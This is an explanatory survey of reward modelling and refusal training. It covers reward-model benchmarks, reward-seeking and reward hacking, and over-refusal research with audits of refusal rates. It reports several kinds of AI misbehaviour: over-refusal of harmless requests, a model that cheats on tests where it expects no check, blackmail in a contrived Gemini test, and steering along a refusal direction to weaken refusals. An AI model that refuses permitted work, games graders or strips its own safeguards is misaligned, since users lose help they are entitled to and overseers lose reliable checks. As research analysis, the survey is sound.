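Most reward model benchmarks pair a good answer with a worse one. A reward model can pass them by scoring general quality, even if its scores depend little on what the particular user asked for. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark that a reward model can't pass by scoring general quality alone.

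They started with 1,097 questions covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each question, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Another model then rewrote the question four times, so that each version suited only one of the answers. For instance, a question about armed robbery became a request for a precise legal definition in one version and for an explanation to teenagers at a community safety workshop in another. The reward model has to score the suitable answer higher than the other three.

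Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models. The best accuracy at choosing between two answers was 70%, against 50% for guessing. The best accuracy at picking the right answer out of four was 49%, against 25% for guessing, so even the best reward model would favour a wrong answer about half the time. The four-way test is closer to how training uses a reward model, because training pushes the policy towards whichever answer scores highest.

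Reward models trained as separate networks did better than the scores implied by DPO. The open model Tulu 3 8B was right on 62.7% of pairs when trained as a separate reward model and on 55.4% when trained with DPO. A general language model that graded each answer separately was right on 43.8%, which is worse than guessing. It probably gave many answers the same grade, and the benchmark counts a tie as a mistake.

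Language models wrote the benchmark's questions and answers, though people inspected a fifth of it. The preferences it tests are about style more than values. Its prompts made the desired style clear, which people often don't do in real use, and the reward models still often chose the wrong answer.

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how reward models perform on datasets they were not trained on. They studied weak-to-strong training, in which a small model supplies the labels for a larger one. Researchers use this setup to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They used six public datasets of comparisons, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained a small "teacher" (1 to 2 billion parameters) on half of one dataset with its original labels, had it relabel the other half, and trained a larger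 "student" (8 billion parameters) on those labels. They then tested both models on that dataset and on the two others of the same type, without further training.

A student could beat its teacher on the dataset it was trained on but have little or no advantage on other datasets. One trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data was 1.48 points more accurate than its teacher on that dataset, but only 0.52 points more accurate on another, RAIL. A student trained on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, with an extra term that encouraged confident predictions, also did well on that dataset but fell 0.39 points behind its teacher on Anthropic's data. The opposite happened with one method, whose student beat its teacher by 9.95 and 6.25 points on two helpfulness datasets it had not trained on, but lost 15.67 points on its training dataset.

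Le and colleagues suspect that training on a single dataset overwrites some of the broadly useful knowledge in the larger model. Their method, ANCHOR, therefore penalises changes to the model's internal representations. It came first or tied for first in 41 of 60 comparisons, but one ANCHOR student still scored 2.61 points lower than its teacher on an unfamiliar dataset.

Some of these differences are small, and each is an average of only three training runs. The datasets also come from different annotators with different instructions, so a drop in accuracy may partly mean that the new annotators wanted something else. That is still a problem for the developer, because a reward model that has learned one group's instructions will apply them even where they don't fit.

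### What the KL penalty can and cannot do

The KL penalty is the standard way to limit how far a language model's answers shift during training. Casper and colleagues note that without it, models in early experiments often learned to write nonsense that scored well.

Gao and colleagues tried several strengths of the penalty. At any given distance from the starting model, a policy trained with the penalty had a higher proxy score but no better gold score. The penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on their training setup.

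The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. A policy can reach the limit through changes that don't affect quality, or do a lot of harm with a small change that stays well within it. Someone still has to choose the limit, and the proxy score doesn't help because it keeps rising after the true reward has started to fall. Casper and colleagues suggest training several reward models and watching for disagreement between them, which may indicate that the policy is producing outputs unlike the reward models' training data.

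### Fresh comparisons

Another remedy is to pause the training, ask people to compare the current policy's answers, and train a new reward model on their choices. This deals with the shift in answers directly. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to estimate the benefit. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage, the gold score becomes

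R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

so the gain over a single stage is βd log k. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, a policy trained in one stage is back to zero at d = 7.4. Covering the same distance in four stages would give a true reward of about 5.1.

Gao and colleagues derived this result without running the experiment. It assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up. It must break down when the stages become very short. More frequent labelling leaves α unchanged, so it does not reduce the error that comes from ordinary noise.

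If developers collect new comparisons too often, they waste information in the labels they already have, but if they wait too long, the policy starts producing answers that the reward model scores unreliably. Casper and colleagues also describe how the process can reinforce the reward model's errors. Features that the model overrates become more common in the policy's answers, and features that it underrates disappear. Once every answer is long and confident, for example, labelers have no short, cautious answer to choose, so their comparisons can no longer correct the mistake. Developers therefore need to keep some variety in the answers they show to labelers, and new labels help only when labelers can tell which answer is better.

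### Broader training data

A developer can also start with more varied data, and there is a fairly strong case that this helps the reward model. If the comparisons include long bad answers and short good ones, length no longer reliably predicts which answer is better. Comparisons from several sources should make it harder for a reward model to learn the habits of one group of annotators.

Developers can also train the policy on many more kinds of task. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, designed to reward traits such as truthfulness, improved a model's behaviour on a range of other alignment tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment with open models and their own data. After 100 training steps, GPT-OSS-20B did better in areas it had not trained on and was more resistant to prompts that gave it a harmful persona.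 The effect was much weaker in the other models they tried. They think their data may not have been good enough for newer models, which also had less room to improve.

Variety of this kind may carry its own risk. *Physics of RL*, which studies a toy mathematical model, hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. A reward-seeking model reasons about what will earn a high reward and acts on that.

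A model can seek reward without reward hacking, which means earning a high reward by doing something its designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of a model that could cheat on a coding task by hardcoding the test results. It works out that a grader would probably notice, so it solves the problem properly. The model has behaved as intended, and nothing in its score shows a problem. But its good behaviour depends on expecting to be caught, so it might cheat where it expects no check.

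In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues set out a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. They argue that developers need to identify these pressures to deal with misaligned traits at the root. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple formula for how traits spread. In each batch of training, a behaviour gains weight in proportion to

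how often it occurs × its average advantage in reward

Reinforcement learning strengthens a behaviour found in 1% of answers with an advantage of 2 as much as one found in 2% of answers with an advantage of 1. The report compared predicted and actual gains in reward across 318 training runs. It found that frequency and advantage together predicted the effects of reinforcement learning better than each behaviour's initial frequency alone.

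Suppose a developer has enough computation for 1,000 batches. If they all come from one environment, a habit that earns reward only there can be reinforced in every batch. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, that habit can be reinforced in only ten batches, while reward-seeking, or working out what the grader wants, can be reinforced in all 1,000. Reward-seeking can therefore become dominant even if it starts out much rarer. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough extra variety in the training could still make reward-seeking dominant when it was made rarer at the start.

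The evidence from real models is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found signs of growing reward-seeking during the training of OpenAI's o3, while *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), by the pseudonymous author vigji, found no such effect in the open model Olmo 3. Neither paper tests the effect of variety directly. The hypothesis is about the tasks used to train the policy, so it doesn't justify collecting a narrower set of human comparisons for the reward model. It does mean that good results across many training tasks are weaker evidence of alignment than they seem, because a model that had learned to look for what the grader rewards would also get them.

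### Which faults better data can fix

Casper and colleagues sorted the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which developers could address by improving RLHF, and fundamental ones, which only a method other than RLHF could fully overcome. They describe the boundary as soft, and many of the fundamental problems can still be reduced.

They thought the shift in answers caused by training was a tractable problem, as was deciding how often to collect new labels. This still seems right, at least where people can judge the new answers. They also thought the difficulty of evaluating reward models was tractable. At the time, researchers mostly evaluated a reward model by training a policy against it and looking at the results, which was slow and expensive. Benchmarks such as RMGAP now test reward models directly, but they cannot show what a policy will find after thousands of training steps.

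One of the problems classed as fundamental is that reward models can generalise badly even when every label is correct, because many different rules can fit the same comparisons. If the accurate answer is also the longer one in every pair, "prefer accuracy" and "prefer length" fit the data equally well, and a million more pairs of the same kind would not distinguish them. A few pairs in which the accurate answer is shorter would, but other rules would still fit the data equally well. Results from Zhou and Li and from Le and colleagues support classing this problem as fundamental. Three years after that classification, reward models were still failing when the preferences or the datasets changed.

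Casper and colleagues also class reward hacking as a fundamental problem, because any imperfect reward can lead to it. The move to checkable rewards fits their definition well, since developers reduced reward hacking in mathematics and programming by using methods other than RLHF. They still rely on some form of learned judgement for requests that no program can check.

The last fundamental problem in this group is that a policy can learn the wrong goal, such as seeking reward, even if every reward during training is correct. This can happen when the wrong goal and the right one lead to the same behaviour on the training tasks. Better comparisons cannot fix this, because the comparisons were already correct. The work on beneficial traits suggests that the choice of training tasks can at least improve how a policy generalises, but the results have replicated unevenly, so developers can't yet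 count on it.

Some faults that look like simple data problems are also hard to fix. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits that Google's Gemini picked up from supervised fine-tuning, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test. Removing the examples that displayed a trait often did not eliminate it. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers eliminated the date confusion and the blackmail, but deleting the same prompts did not. Engels and Nanda still don't know exactly which features of the remaining data cause these behaviours.

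## How models learn to refuse and why they refuse the wrong requests

A model that follows instructions will also follow harmful ones unless its developer trains it not to. OpenAI mostly left this training out of InstructGPT. Its labelers put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness when they produced the training data, and reversed that order only in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues explain that a different order in training would have required difficult design decisions, which they left to later work. The model usually obeyed harmful instructions, and they call this perhaps its greatest limitation.

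Deciding what counts as harm was one difficulty. Early in the project, OpenAI asked labelers to mark whether each answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because labelers had to guess how somebody would use the text. An insulting paragraph does harm if a chatbot sends it to a customer, but it may be useful to an engineer who needs examples for training a toxicity filter. OpenAI switched to narrower questions, such as whether an answer contained violent content or would be inappropriate for a customer assistant.

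### Helpful and harmless preferences

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected two separate sets of comparisons. For the helpfulness set, crowdworkers asked a model for help with tasks such as writing or planning, and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. For the harmlessness set, they tried to provoke the model into doing something harmful, such as planning a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply. Anthropic mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

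A reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. This is expected, because a reward model that has learned only to favour helpful replies will score a good plan for the robbery above a refusal. Training on a mixture of both sets worked better. Larger reward models did well on both sets and depended less on the exact proportions of the mixture.

The policy was harder to get right. Earlier in the project, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure at all. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. To get a very good harmlessness score, the model probably only has to recognise harmful requests and reply with something like "I can't answer that". Helpful replies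 take more skill, so the model learns them more slowly. By the end of training, the policy's harmlessness score was near the top of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness score was still ordinary.

The way Anthropic collected the data made this worse. Crowdworkers always chose the more harmful reply, so the conversations deteriorated and contained few examples of a good response to a harmful request. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that would explain why a request is harmful and perhaps try to talk the user out of it, which they call a "hostage negotiator". The model learned from these comparisons what to avoid, but little about how to respond in this better way. The researchers partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, and they planned to have crowdworkers choose the best reply in future.

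Training a model on more helpfulness prompts makes it refuse less often, but doesn't necessarily make it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. More recent research has looked at why this distinction is hard to teach.

### Refusal triggers

Over-refusal, or declining a harmless request, often starts with the wording of the harmful examples in the training data. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi et al., 2026) gives the example of a request for help creating a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as genuine customers. A developer trains the model to refuse this request because the deception is harmful, but asking for help, creating a video and endorsing a product are harmless. Training raises the probability of a refusal after the whole request, so the model can come to associate refusal with the harmless parts too. The paper calls these harmless cues refusal triggers.

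To test the idea, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request. A request for steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became one for steps to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely". If GPT-4o would not answer the new version, they tried again.

They then trained an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which had refused only 3.63% of the rewritten requests. After training on harmful requests alone, it refused all the rewritten requests. When the researchers added ordinary harmless requests to the training and gave these 80% of the weight, it still refused 71%. The model refused fewer requests when they were worded more loosely, but it still refused 45% of the loosest versions. The loosest version of the filing cabinet request, for example, asks only how to obtain documents safely from an office.

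The ordinary requests came from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, and most of them had little in common with the harmful ones. A model trained with about 22,000 of them refused 96% of the problems in a test of school mathematics. Xue and colleagues replaced the Alpaca examples with 248 harmless requests built from the triggers, and refusals of the mathematics problems fell to 1%. On a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, refusals fell from nearly 100% to 59%, still far above the 17% from before the safety training. But the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse on one benchmark rose from 1.4% to 8%, compared with 86% before the safety training.

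These figures are based on a search for refusal phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". They come from supervised fine-tuning, but a reward model could plausibly learn the same association. If refusals win most of the comparisons that mention locks or weapons, the reward model can predict most of those results by favouring refusal whenever those words appear, much as it can learn to favour long answers.

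### Why correct labels may not be enough

An obvious remedy is to add harmless requests that look harmful to the training data and label them correctly. This can help less than one might expect, because training on one request also changes how the model responds to others. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, describe the effect of training a model to refuse a harmful request x with an approximate rule:

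change in P(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

x′ is another request, and K measures how strongly a change to the network's parameters for one request affects its output on the other. Programmers talk about "killing" a process when they mean stopping a program. If K is high between a question about killing a Python process and a question about killing a person, teaching the model to refuse the second makes it more likely to refuse the first.

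Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The two larger models learned to resist more than 90% of harmful requests, but they also came to refuse more than 20% of harmless look-alikes. In the smallest model, the similarity (K) between harmful requests and look-alikes was high and stayed fairly stable throughout training, so ordinary fine-tuning had done little to separate them. During the early and middle stages of training, the probability of refusing even a request to describe how a hurricane forms was about 10%.

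Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, asked why models still refuse look-alikes, harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, when every training label is correct. They compared the gradients of different examples, meaning the changes each example would make to the network's parameters. Harmful examples all push the parameters in much the same direction, so their effects accumulate, while the look-alikes push in more scattered directions. The combined push from the harmful examples is also closer to the one that would teach the model to refuse the look-alikes than to the one that would teach it to answer them.

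The researchers express the result as a margin for each look-alike request x:

m = log P(refusal | x) − log P(helpful answer | x)

Training on the correct, helpful answer to a request lowers m, but training on harmful examples can raise it again. If the second effect is stronger, the model refuses the request, even though the request appeared in training only with a helpful answer.

They also plotted the internal activity of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Harmful requests and harmless look-alikes were visibly separate at layer 13 but overlapped more and more in later layers. So the model may represent the difference partway through and then partly lose it before producing an answer. But this evidence comes from two-dimensional plots, which leave out most of what the network represents.

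Both teams try to make the model better at separating harmful requests from look-alikes. Lu and colleagues add a stage before safety training that pushes apart the model's internal representations of the two. Chen and colleagues also push these representations apart, and they remove from each look-alike's gradient the part along the directions shared by harmful examples. They considered giving the harmful examples less weight instead, but warn that this could weaken the model's refusal of harmful requests. Their method reduced over-refusal by up to 14% more, in relative terms, than the next-best method they tested, with no loss of safety.

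### The refusal direction

Researchers can also change how often a model refuses without retraining it. At each layer, a network represents the text it is processing as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In many chat models, moving this point in a particular direction, called the refusal direction, makes a refusal more likely, and moving it the opposite way makes a refusal less likely. Researchers often estimate this direction by subtracting the average activations on harmless prompts from the average activations on harmful ones.

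If v is the refusal direction and h is the current list of activations, steering replaces h with

h − λv

where λ sets the size of the change. A positive λ discourages refusal and a negative one encourages it.

Steering every prompt this way would suppress correct refusals along with mistaken ones. A method called SCANS therefore uses a classifier to decide how to adjust the activations for each prompt. Another method finds a separate direction for mistaken refusals and removes that instead. Lu and colleagues object that SCANS and similar methods rely on a clear separation between the activations for harmful requests and for harmless look-alikes, which often doesn't exist. They add that removing a badly estimated direction can make the model's answers worse. Steering also gives anyone who has a copy of a model's weights an easy way to weaken its refusals.

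### Counting both errors

A model that refuses everything would look perfect in a test that contained only harmful requests. Evaluating refusals therefore takes two measurements:

over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless request)

harmful-compliance rate = P(unsafe answer | harmful request)

A model can respond safely to a harmful request, for instance by correcting a hateful claim, and such replies don't count as harmful compliance.

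In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) used four benchmarks to measure how often 21 open models refused harmless requests and how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. Two of the tested models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, also judged more than seven million responses. The two rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.032).

The table shows results for four of the models on OR-Bench, a benchmark of borderline prompts. The last two columns apply these rates to an imaginary service that receives 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful borderline prompts.

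| Model | Over-refusal rate | Harmful-compliance rate | Wrong refusals | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 1,001 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 23 | 297 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 72 | 2 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 3,663 | 117 |

Llama makes about three times as many mistakes as DeepSeek, but almost all of them are wrong refusals, while most of DeepSeek's are unsafe answers. Qwen makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than Llama, and Airavata, an Indian model, makes more of both. Llama refused, for example, a harmless request for help creating a website for debatable content with a focus on freedom of speech.

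Training a model to give fewer unsafe answers can still make it refuse more safe requests, even though the two errors aren't correlated. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. In one version, the average rate of unsafe answers on three general benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but refusals of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, a test of over-refusal, rose from 2% to 74%.

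These results are compatible because a model's error rates depend on both how well it can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and how suspicious a request has to look before it refuses. Making a given model refuse more readily reduces unsafe answers but increases wrong refusals. A model that is better at distinguishing requests can make fewer errors of both kinds. The 21 models differ in both respects, so comparing them can hide the trade-off each developer faces.

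López-Ávila and colleagues also generated pairs of prompts on the same political topic, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer, and added them to the training. This reduced wrong refusals on new pairs from 32.94% to 4.16%, while correct refusals fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%. Like the experiment with 248 trigger-based examples, this result suggests that harmless examples are most useful when they closely resemble harmful ones.

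The audit's figures for harmful compliance are less certain than those for over-refusal, because Al Hasan and Biswas's two judges largely agreed on over-refusal but often disagreed about which answers were unsafe. Most of the models are also small and a few years old. Refusal patterns were fairly stable within a model family, though, which suggests that they depend more on a developer's approach to post-training than on model size.

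### Uneven treatment of groups

Average error rates can hide large differences between social groups. On ToxiGen, a benchmark of statements about minorities, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of harmless prompts overall, but 16.32% of those about Jewish people and 11.52% of those about Latinos. When a user wrote of being proud to be Jewish, Llama-3-8B replied that it could not provide a response that people might see as discriminatory. Refusal triggers could explain this. If a group's name appears often in hateful training examples, the name alone may cause a refusal.

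Models responded less safely to hostile prompts about disability. Airavata gave unsafe answers to 8.99% of the prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any group and model in the audit. A DeepSeek model had to choose between two sets of insulting words to describe mentally ill people, and it picked one rather than refusing.

A model that treats every group alike will still refuse more prompts about one group if more of those prompts are hostile. Al Hasan and Biswas adjusted for this, which changed some refusal rates by up to 2.16 percentage points. That change is too small to explain differences as large as the one for prompts about Jewish people.

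### Refusals by leading models in 2026

Anthropic's tests suggest that its recent models seldom refuse harmless requests. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes the model's over-refusal rates as among the lowest of any recent model, and reports that it still responded harmlessly to most harmful requests. In September, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude models. The model handled harmful requests better when the system prompt, the text a developer puts before every conversation, included safety instructions.

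Some wrong refusals come from classifiers, which are separate systems that check requests or answers and can block them. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said queries on some topics would go to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. It had tuned these safeguards "conservatively" and expected them to catch some harmless requests, though they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

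Users in some fields encountered refusals far more often. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that the testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, evaluators reported that the model refused about 35% of tasks. By September, Anthropic had reduced false alarms for the next version, Fable 5.1. But it also chose a wider safety margin because the new model was better at cyberattacks, so the classifiers still blocked some harmless uses.

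Preference training did not cause these refusals, and improving it would not remove them. But whether developers tune a classifier or train a model to refuse, they have to decide how many wrong refusals to accept to prevent an unsafe answer.

### How likely harm must be to justify refusing

In the example with 10,000 prompts, Llama wrongly refuses about 977 more requests than DeepSeek but gives 294 fewer unsafe answers. Llama is the better choice if an unsafe answer is more than 3.3 times as bad as a wrong refusal. If only 1% of the prompts were harmful, instead of 10%, an unsafe answer would have to be about 37 times as bad. A model that suits a service with many malicious users may therefore be a poor choice for one with few.

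The same reasoning applies to a single request. Let p be the probability that answering would be harmful, C_h the cost of wrongly answering, and C_r the cost of wrongly refusing. Then

expected cost of answering = p · C_h

expected cost of refusing = (1 − p) · C_r

Refusing is better when p · C_h is greater than (1 − p) · C_r. Rearranging this gives a threshold:

refuse when p > C_r / (C_r + C_h)

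If refusing a harmless request is as bad as answering a harmful one, the model should refuse when harm is more likely than not. If answering a harmful request is nine times as bad, the model should refuse whenever the probability of harm is above 10%. If answering a harmful question about a dangerous pathogen is 10,000 times as bad, the threshold is about 0.01%, and the model should refuse almost any question that seems even slightly dangerous. Someone who accepts that estimate could defend blocking nearly all biology questions, but someone who puts more value on helping biologists would not.

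The formula assumes the model either answers in full or refuses. OpenAI's safe-completion training also allows partial answers. Models that use tools can do harm through their actions as well as their words.

In preference training, nobody has to write down how bad each kind of mistake is. The instructions to labelers and the mixture of helpful and harmful examples determine this implicitly. A comparison records which answer a labeler preferred but not how much worse the other one was. If labelers choose the refusal whenever they think a request is more likely harmful than not, the reward model will learn to favor refusal once the chance of harm passes about 50%, whether the request is for a rude joke or a recipe for poison, unless the labelers take the stakes into account. Bai and colleagues saw "no good reason" to use the reward model's score directly as the reward, and suggested that penalizing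 bad behavior more strongly might be better.

### Political criticism and the choice of costs

Better measurement can improve the estimate of p, but it can't settle how bad each mistake is. Reasonable people can disagree about that value judgement, for example over requests to criticise political leaders.

*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) is a study by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post. In March 2026, the Board asked ten commercial models to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders, institutions and governments in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no such laws or seldom enforce them. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about places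 that enforce these laws and 14% about the others. The Board sent every request in English from an internet address in Australia, where the restrictive laws did not apply.

The models differed greatly. xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused none about the permissive places but 30% about the restrictive ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% and 59%. Asked five times for a flyer against each leader, Claude always wrote one against Donald Trump and King Charles III, but never against Xi Jinping, Mohammed bin Salman or the king of Thailand. When it refused, it sometimes wrote that it would not criticise any political leader.

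The Oversight Board could not determine the cause, but it lists biases in the training data, side effects of alignment training and deliberate restrictions as possibilities. According to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), a separate study in *Nature* found that American models were vulnerable to government influence through their training data when they trained on text in other languages. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it replied that China is not generally considered one. When they asked in Chinese, it replied that this depends on the definition of democracy. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots.

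The results for Taiwan suggest that local law does not fully explain the refusals. Taiwan protects free speech well, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. The model may have learned to refuse requests that mention Taiwan because the name often appears in text about disputes with China, though the Board did not test this.

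Whether these refusals are mistakes depends on what one values. The Board relies on international human rights law, which protects political criticism, so it treats a refusal to write a flyer as a loss of free expression. The models' stated reasons often mentioned danger to people or local law. A developer who thinks mainly of a user in Bangkok, who could go to prison for the flyer, will set C_h high, while one who thinks mainly of a Thai exile in Brisbane will set C_r high. The two developers could agree on every fact about the request and still want different responses. Answering every such request is also a value judgment, because it gives little weight to the danger for the user in Bangkok.

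A model may refuse more often because its developer considered the risk and decided to be cautious, or because of an association that nobody intended. The refusal rate doesn't show which, and neither does the model's own explanation. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited a rule about political leaders that it did not apply to Trump. The Board warns that such explanations are unreliable, and recommends that developers tell users when a law, a government request or a company policy has affected an answer.

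## Refusal when intent is unclear and when models use tools

A simple rule for when to refuse works less well if the user's intent is unclear or the model can use tools. A chemistry teacher and a poisoner may ask the same question, and a general answer might help the teacher a lot but the poisoner very little. A model connected to a bank's payment system can do harm by making a payment, even if the text it writes is harmless.

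### One question in two wordings

The answer to a dual-use request can serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and the request's text does not reveal which the user intends. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests to OpenAI's reasoning model o3 for the same technical details about igniting fireworks. One read like an engineering exercise, and o3 treated it as a calculation and answered in full. The other began "Tell me how to", and o3 classed it as a request for instructions on explosives and refused without offering any other help.

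Wording is some evidence of intent, so a model could reasonably be more suspicious of one request than of the other. But neither user gave a reason for asking, and a full answer would be equally useful to a bomb-maker in both cases. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a summary of the research for general readers, points out that such a user might be planning a Fourth of July display, doing a school project or building explosives. People with bad intentions rarely announce them, so a model that can only answer or refuse has to guess the user's intent.

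### Earlier attempts to make refusals more precise

OpenAI had already tried to improve refusals by putting its rules in a form that a model could apply. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes what went wrong when the company relied on human comparisons alone. Some annotators who ranked answers about self-harm favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which does not help users elsewhere. After the first training run on human safety data, the model refused every harmless prompt in the test set. The data contained too few examples of annotators ranking such refusals low, and the team had to fix it.

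Rule-based rewards break a policy down into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. Training then adds a weighted sum of these estimates to the usual score:

total reward = reward model score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is a probability and each w is a weight. Mu and colleagues chose the weights so that, for a given prompt, the ideal answer would score above the flawed ones. They needed only 518 human-labelled answers, which they used to tune the grader's instructions.

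Members of the research team, who did not know which model had written which answer, then compared three versions of a large model:

| Training data | Answers free of unsafe content | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules prevented most of the over-refusal that came with the human safety data, though they let through a few more unsafe answers. The policy still specified in advance, for each category of request, whether the model should refuse briefly, refuse with sympathy or comply.

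OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the method the company used for its o-series reasoning models. In RLHF and in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the developer uses written rules to decide which answers are better, but the model is trained only on the results and has to infer the rules from them. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the rules themselves. OpenAI began with a reasoning model trained to be helpful without any safety data. It placed the relevant part of the safety policy before each safety-related prompt and recorded the model's reasoning and answer. It then deleted the policy text and fine-tuned the model on what remained, so that the model learned to recall the policy without being given it. Finally, OpenAI trained the model with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that was given the policy.

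OpenAI reported that o1, the first model it trained this way, was better than GPT-4o both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. But OpenAI trained o3 the same way, and o3 still treated the two fireworks requests differently. Teaching o3 the policy didn't prevent this, because the policy made the decision depend on what the user seemed to want.

### Safe-completion training

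Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, focuses on the safety of the model's answer rather than on the user's request. OpenAI first had to rewrite its policy on illicit behaviour. The old version required the model to refuse any prompt that requested, or closely resembled a request for, "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing. Under the new one, the test is whether the model's response would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work but not specific, usable guidance. Intent still matters when the user makes it plain. If someone writes that they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give them even general information that it would give to others.

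The next step is supervised fine-tuning. It works as in deliberative alignment, except that the instructions no longer tell the model to choose between complying and refusing. The model chooses from three response modes:

- **Direct answer:** the model answers fully, because the request is harmless.
- **Safe completion:** the model gives general guidance without operational detail, because the policy restricts the subject but does not forbid it.
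- **Refusal with redirection:** the model declines, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives, because it cannot safely meet even part of the request.

Reinforcement learning then refines the model's choices. One grader gives each response a safety score s from 0 to 1, where 1 means full compliance with the policy, 0 means a severe or definite violation, and values in between mean minor or borderline ones. Another gives a helpfulness score h from 0 to 1. A response can earn a high h by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering something useful instead. The reward is the product of the two scores:

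r = h × s

Suppose the model tries three responses to a dual-use request, with invented scores:

| Response | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with dangerous detail | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Safe outline | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

Training makes the safe outline more likely. If the reward were the sum of the scores, the outline would still get the highest reward, 1.6, but the dangerous answer would get 1 and the bare refusal 1.1, so a small grading error could put the dangerous answer ahead of the refusal. When the scores are multiplied, an answer with a safety score of 0 gets a reward of 0, however helpful it is.

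A high h can make up for a minor violation, though. A very detailed answer with h = 1 and s = 0.7 would earn 0.7, more than the outline. How much detail the model learns to give therefore depends on how harshly the safety grader scores borderline answers, which is a judgment about how bad the possible harm is. As with any learned reward, both graders can also make mistakes that the policy learns to exploit.

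The earlier calculation of expected costs shows why a middle option helps. When a harmful answer cost nine times as much as a wrong refusal (9 against 1), the threshold for refusing was a probability of harm, p, of 10%. Now suppose that an outline does a tenth of the harm of a full answer, and that a legitimate user who receives one loses 0.4 instead of 1:

expected cost of an outline = 0.9p + 0.4(1 − p)

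With these invented numbers, the full answer is best when p is below about 5%, the outline when p is between 5% and 40%, and the refusal when p is above 40%. The outline replaces some of the riskier full answers and many refusals, so both kinds of mistake about the user do less harm.

### Comparisons with refusal training

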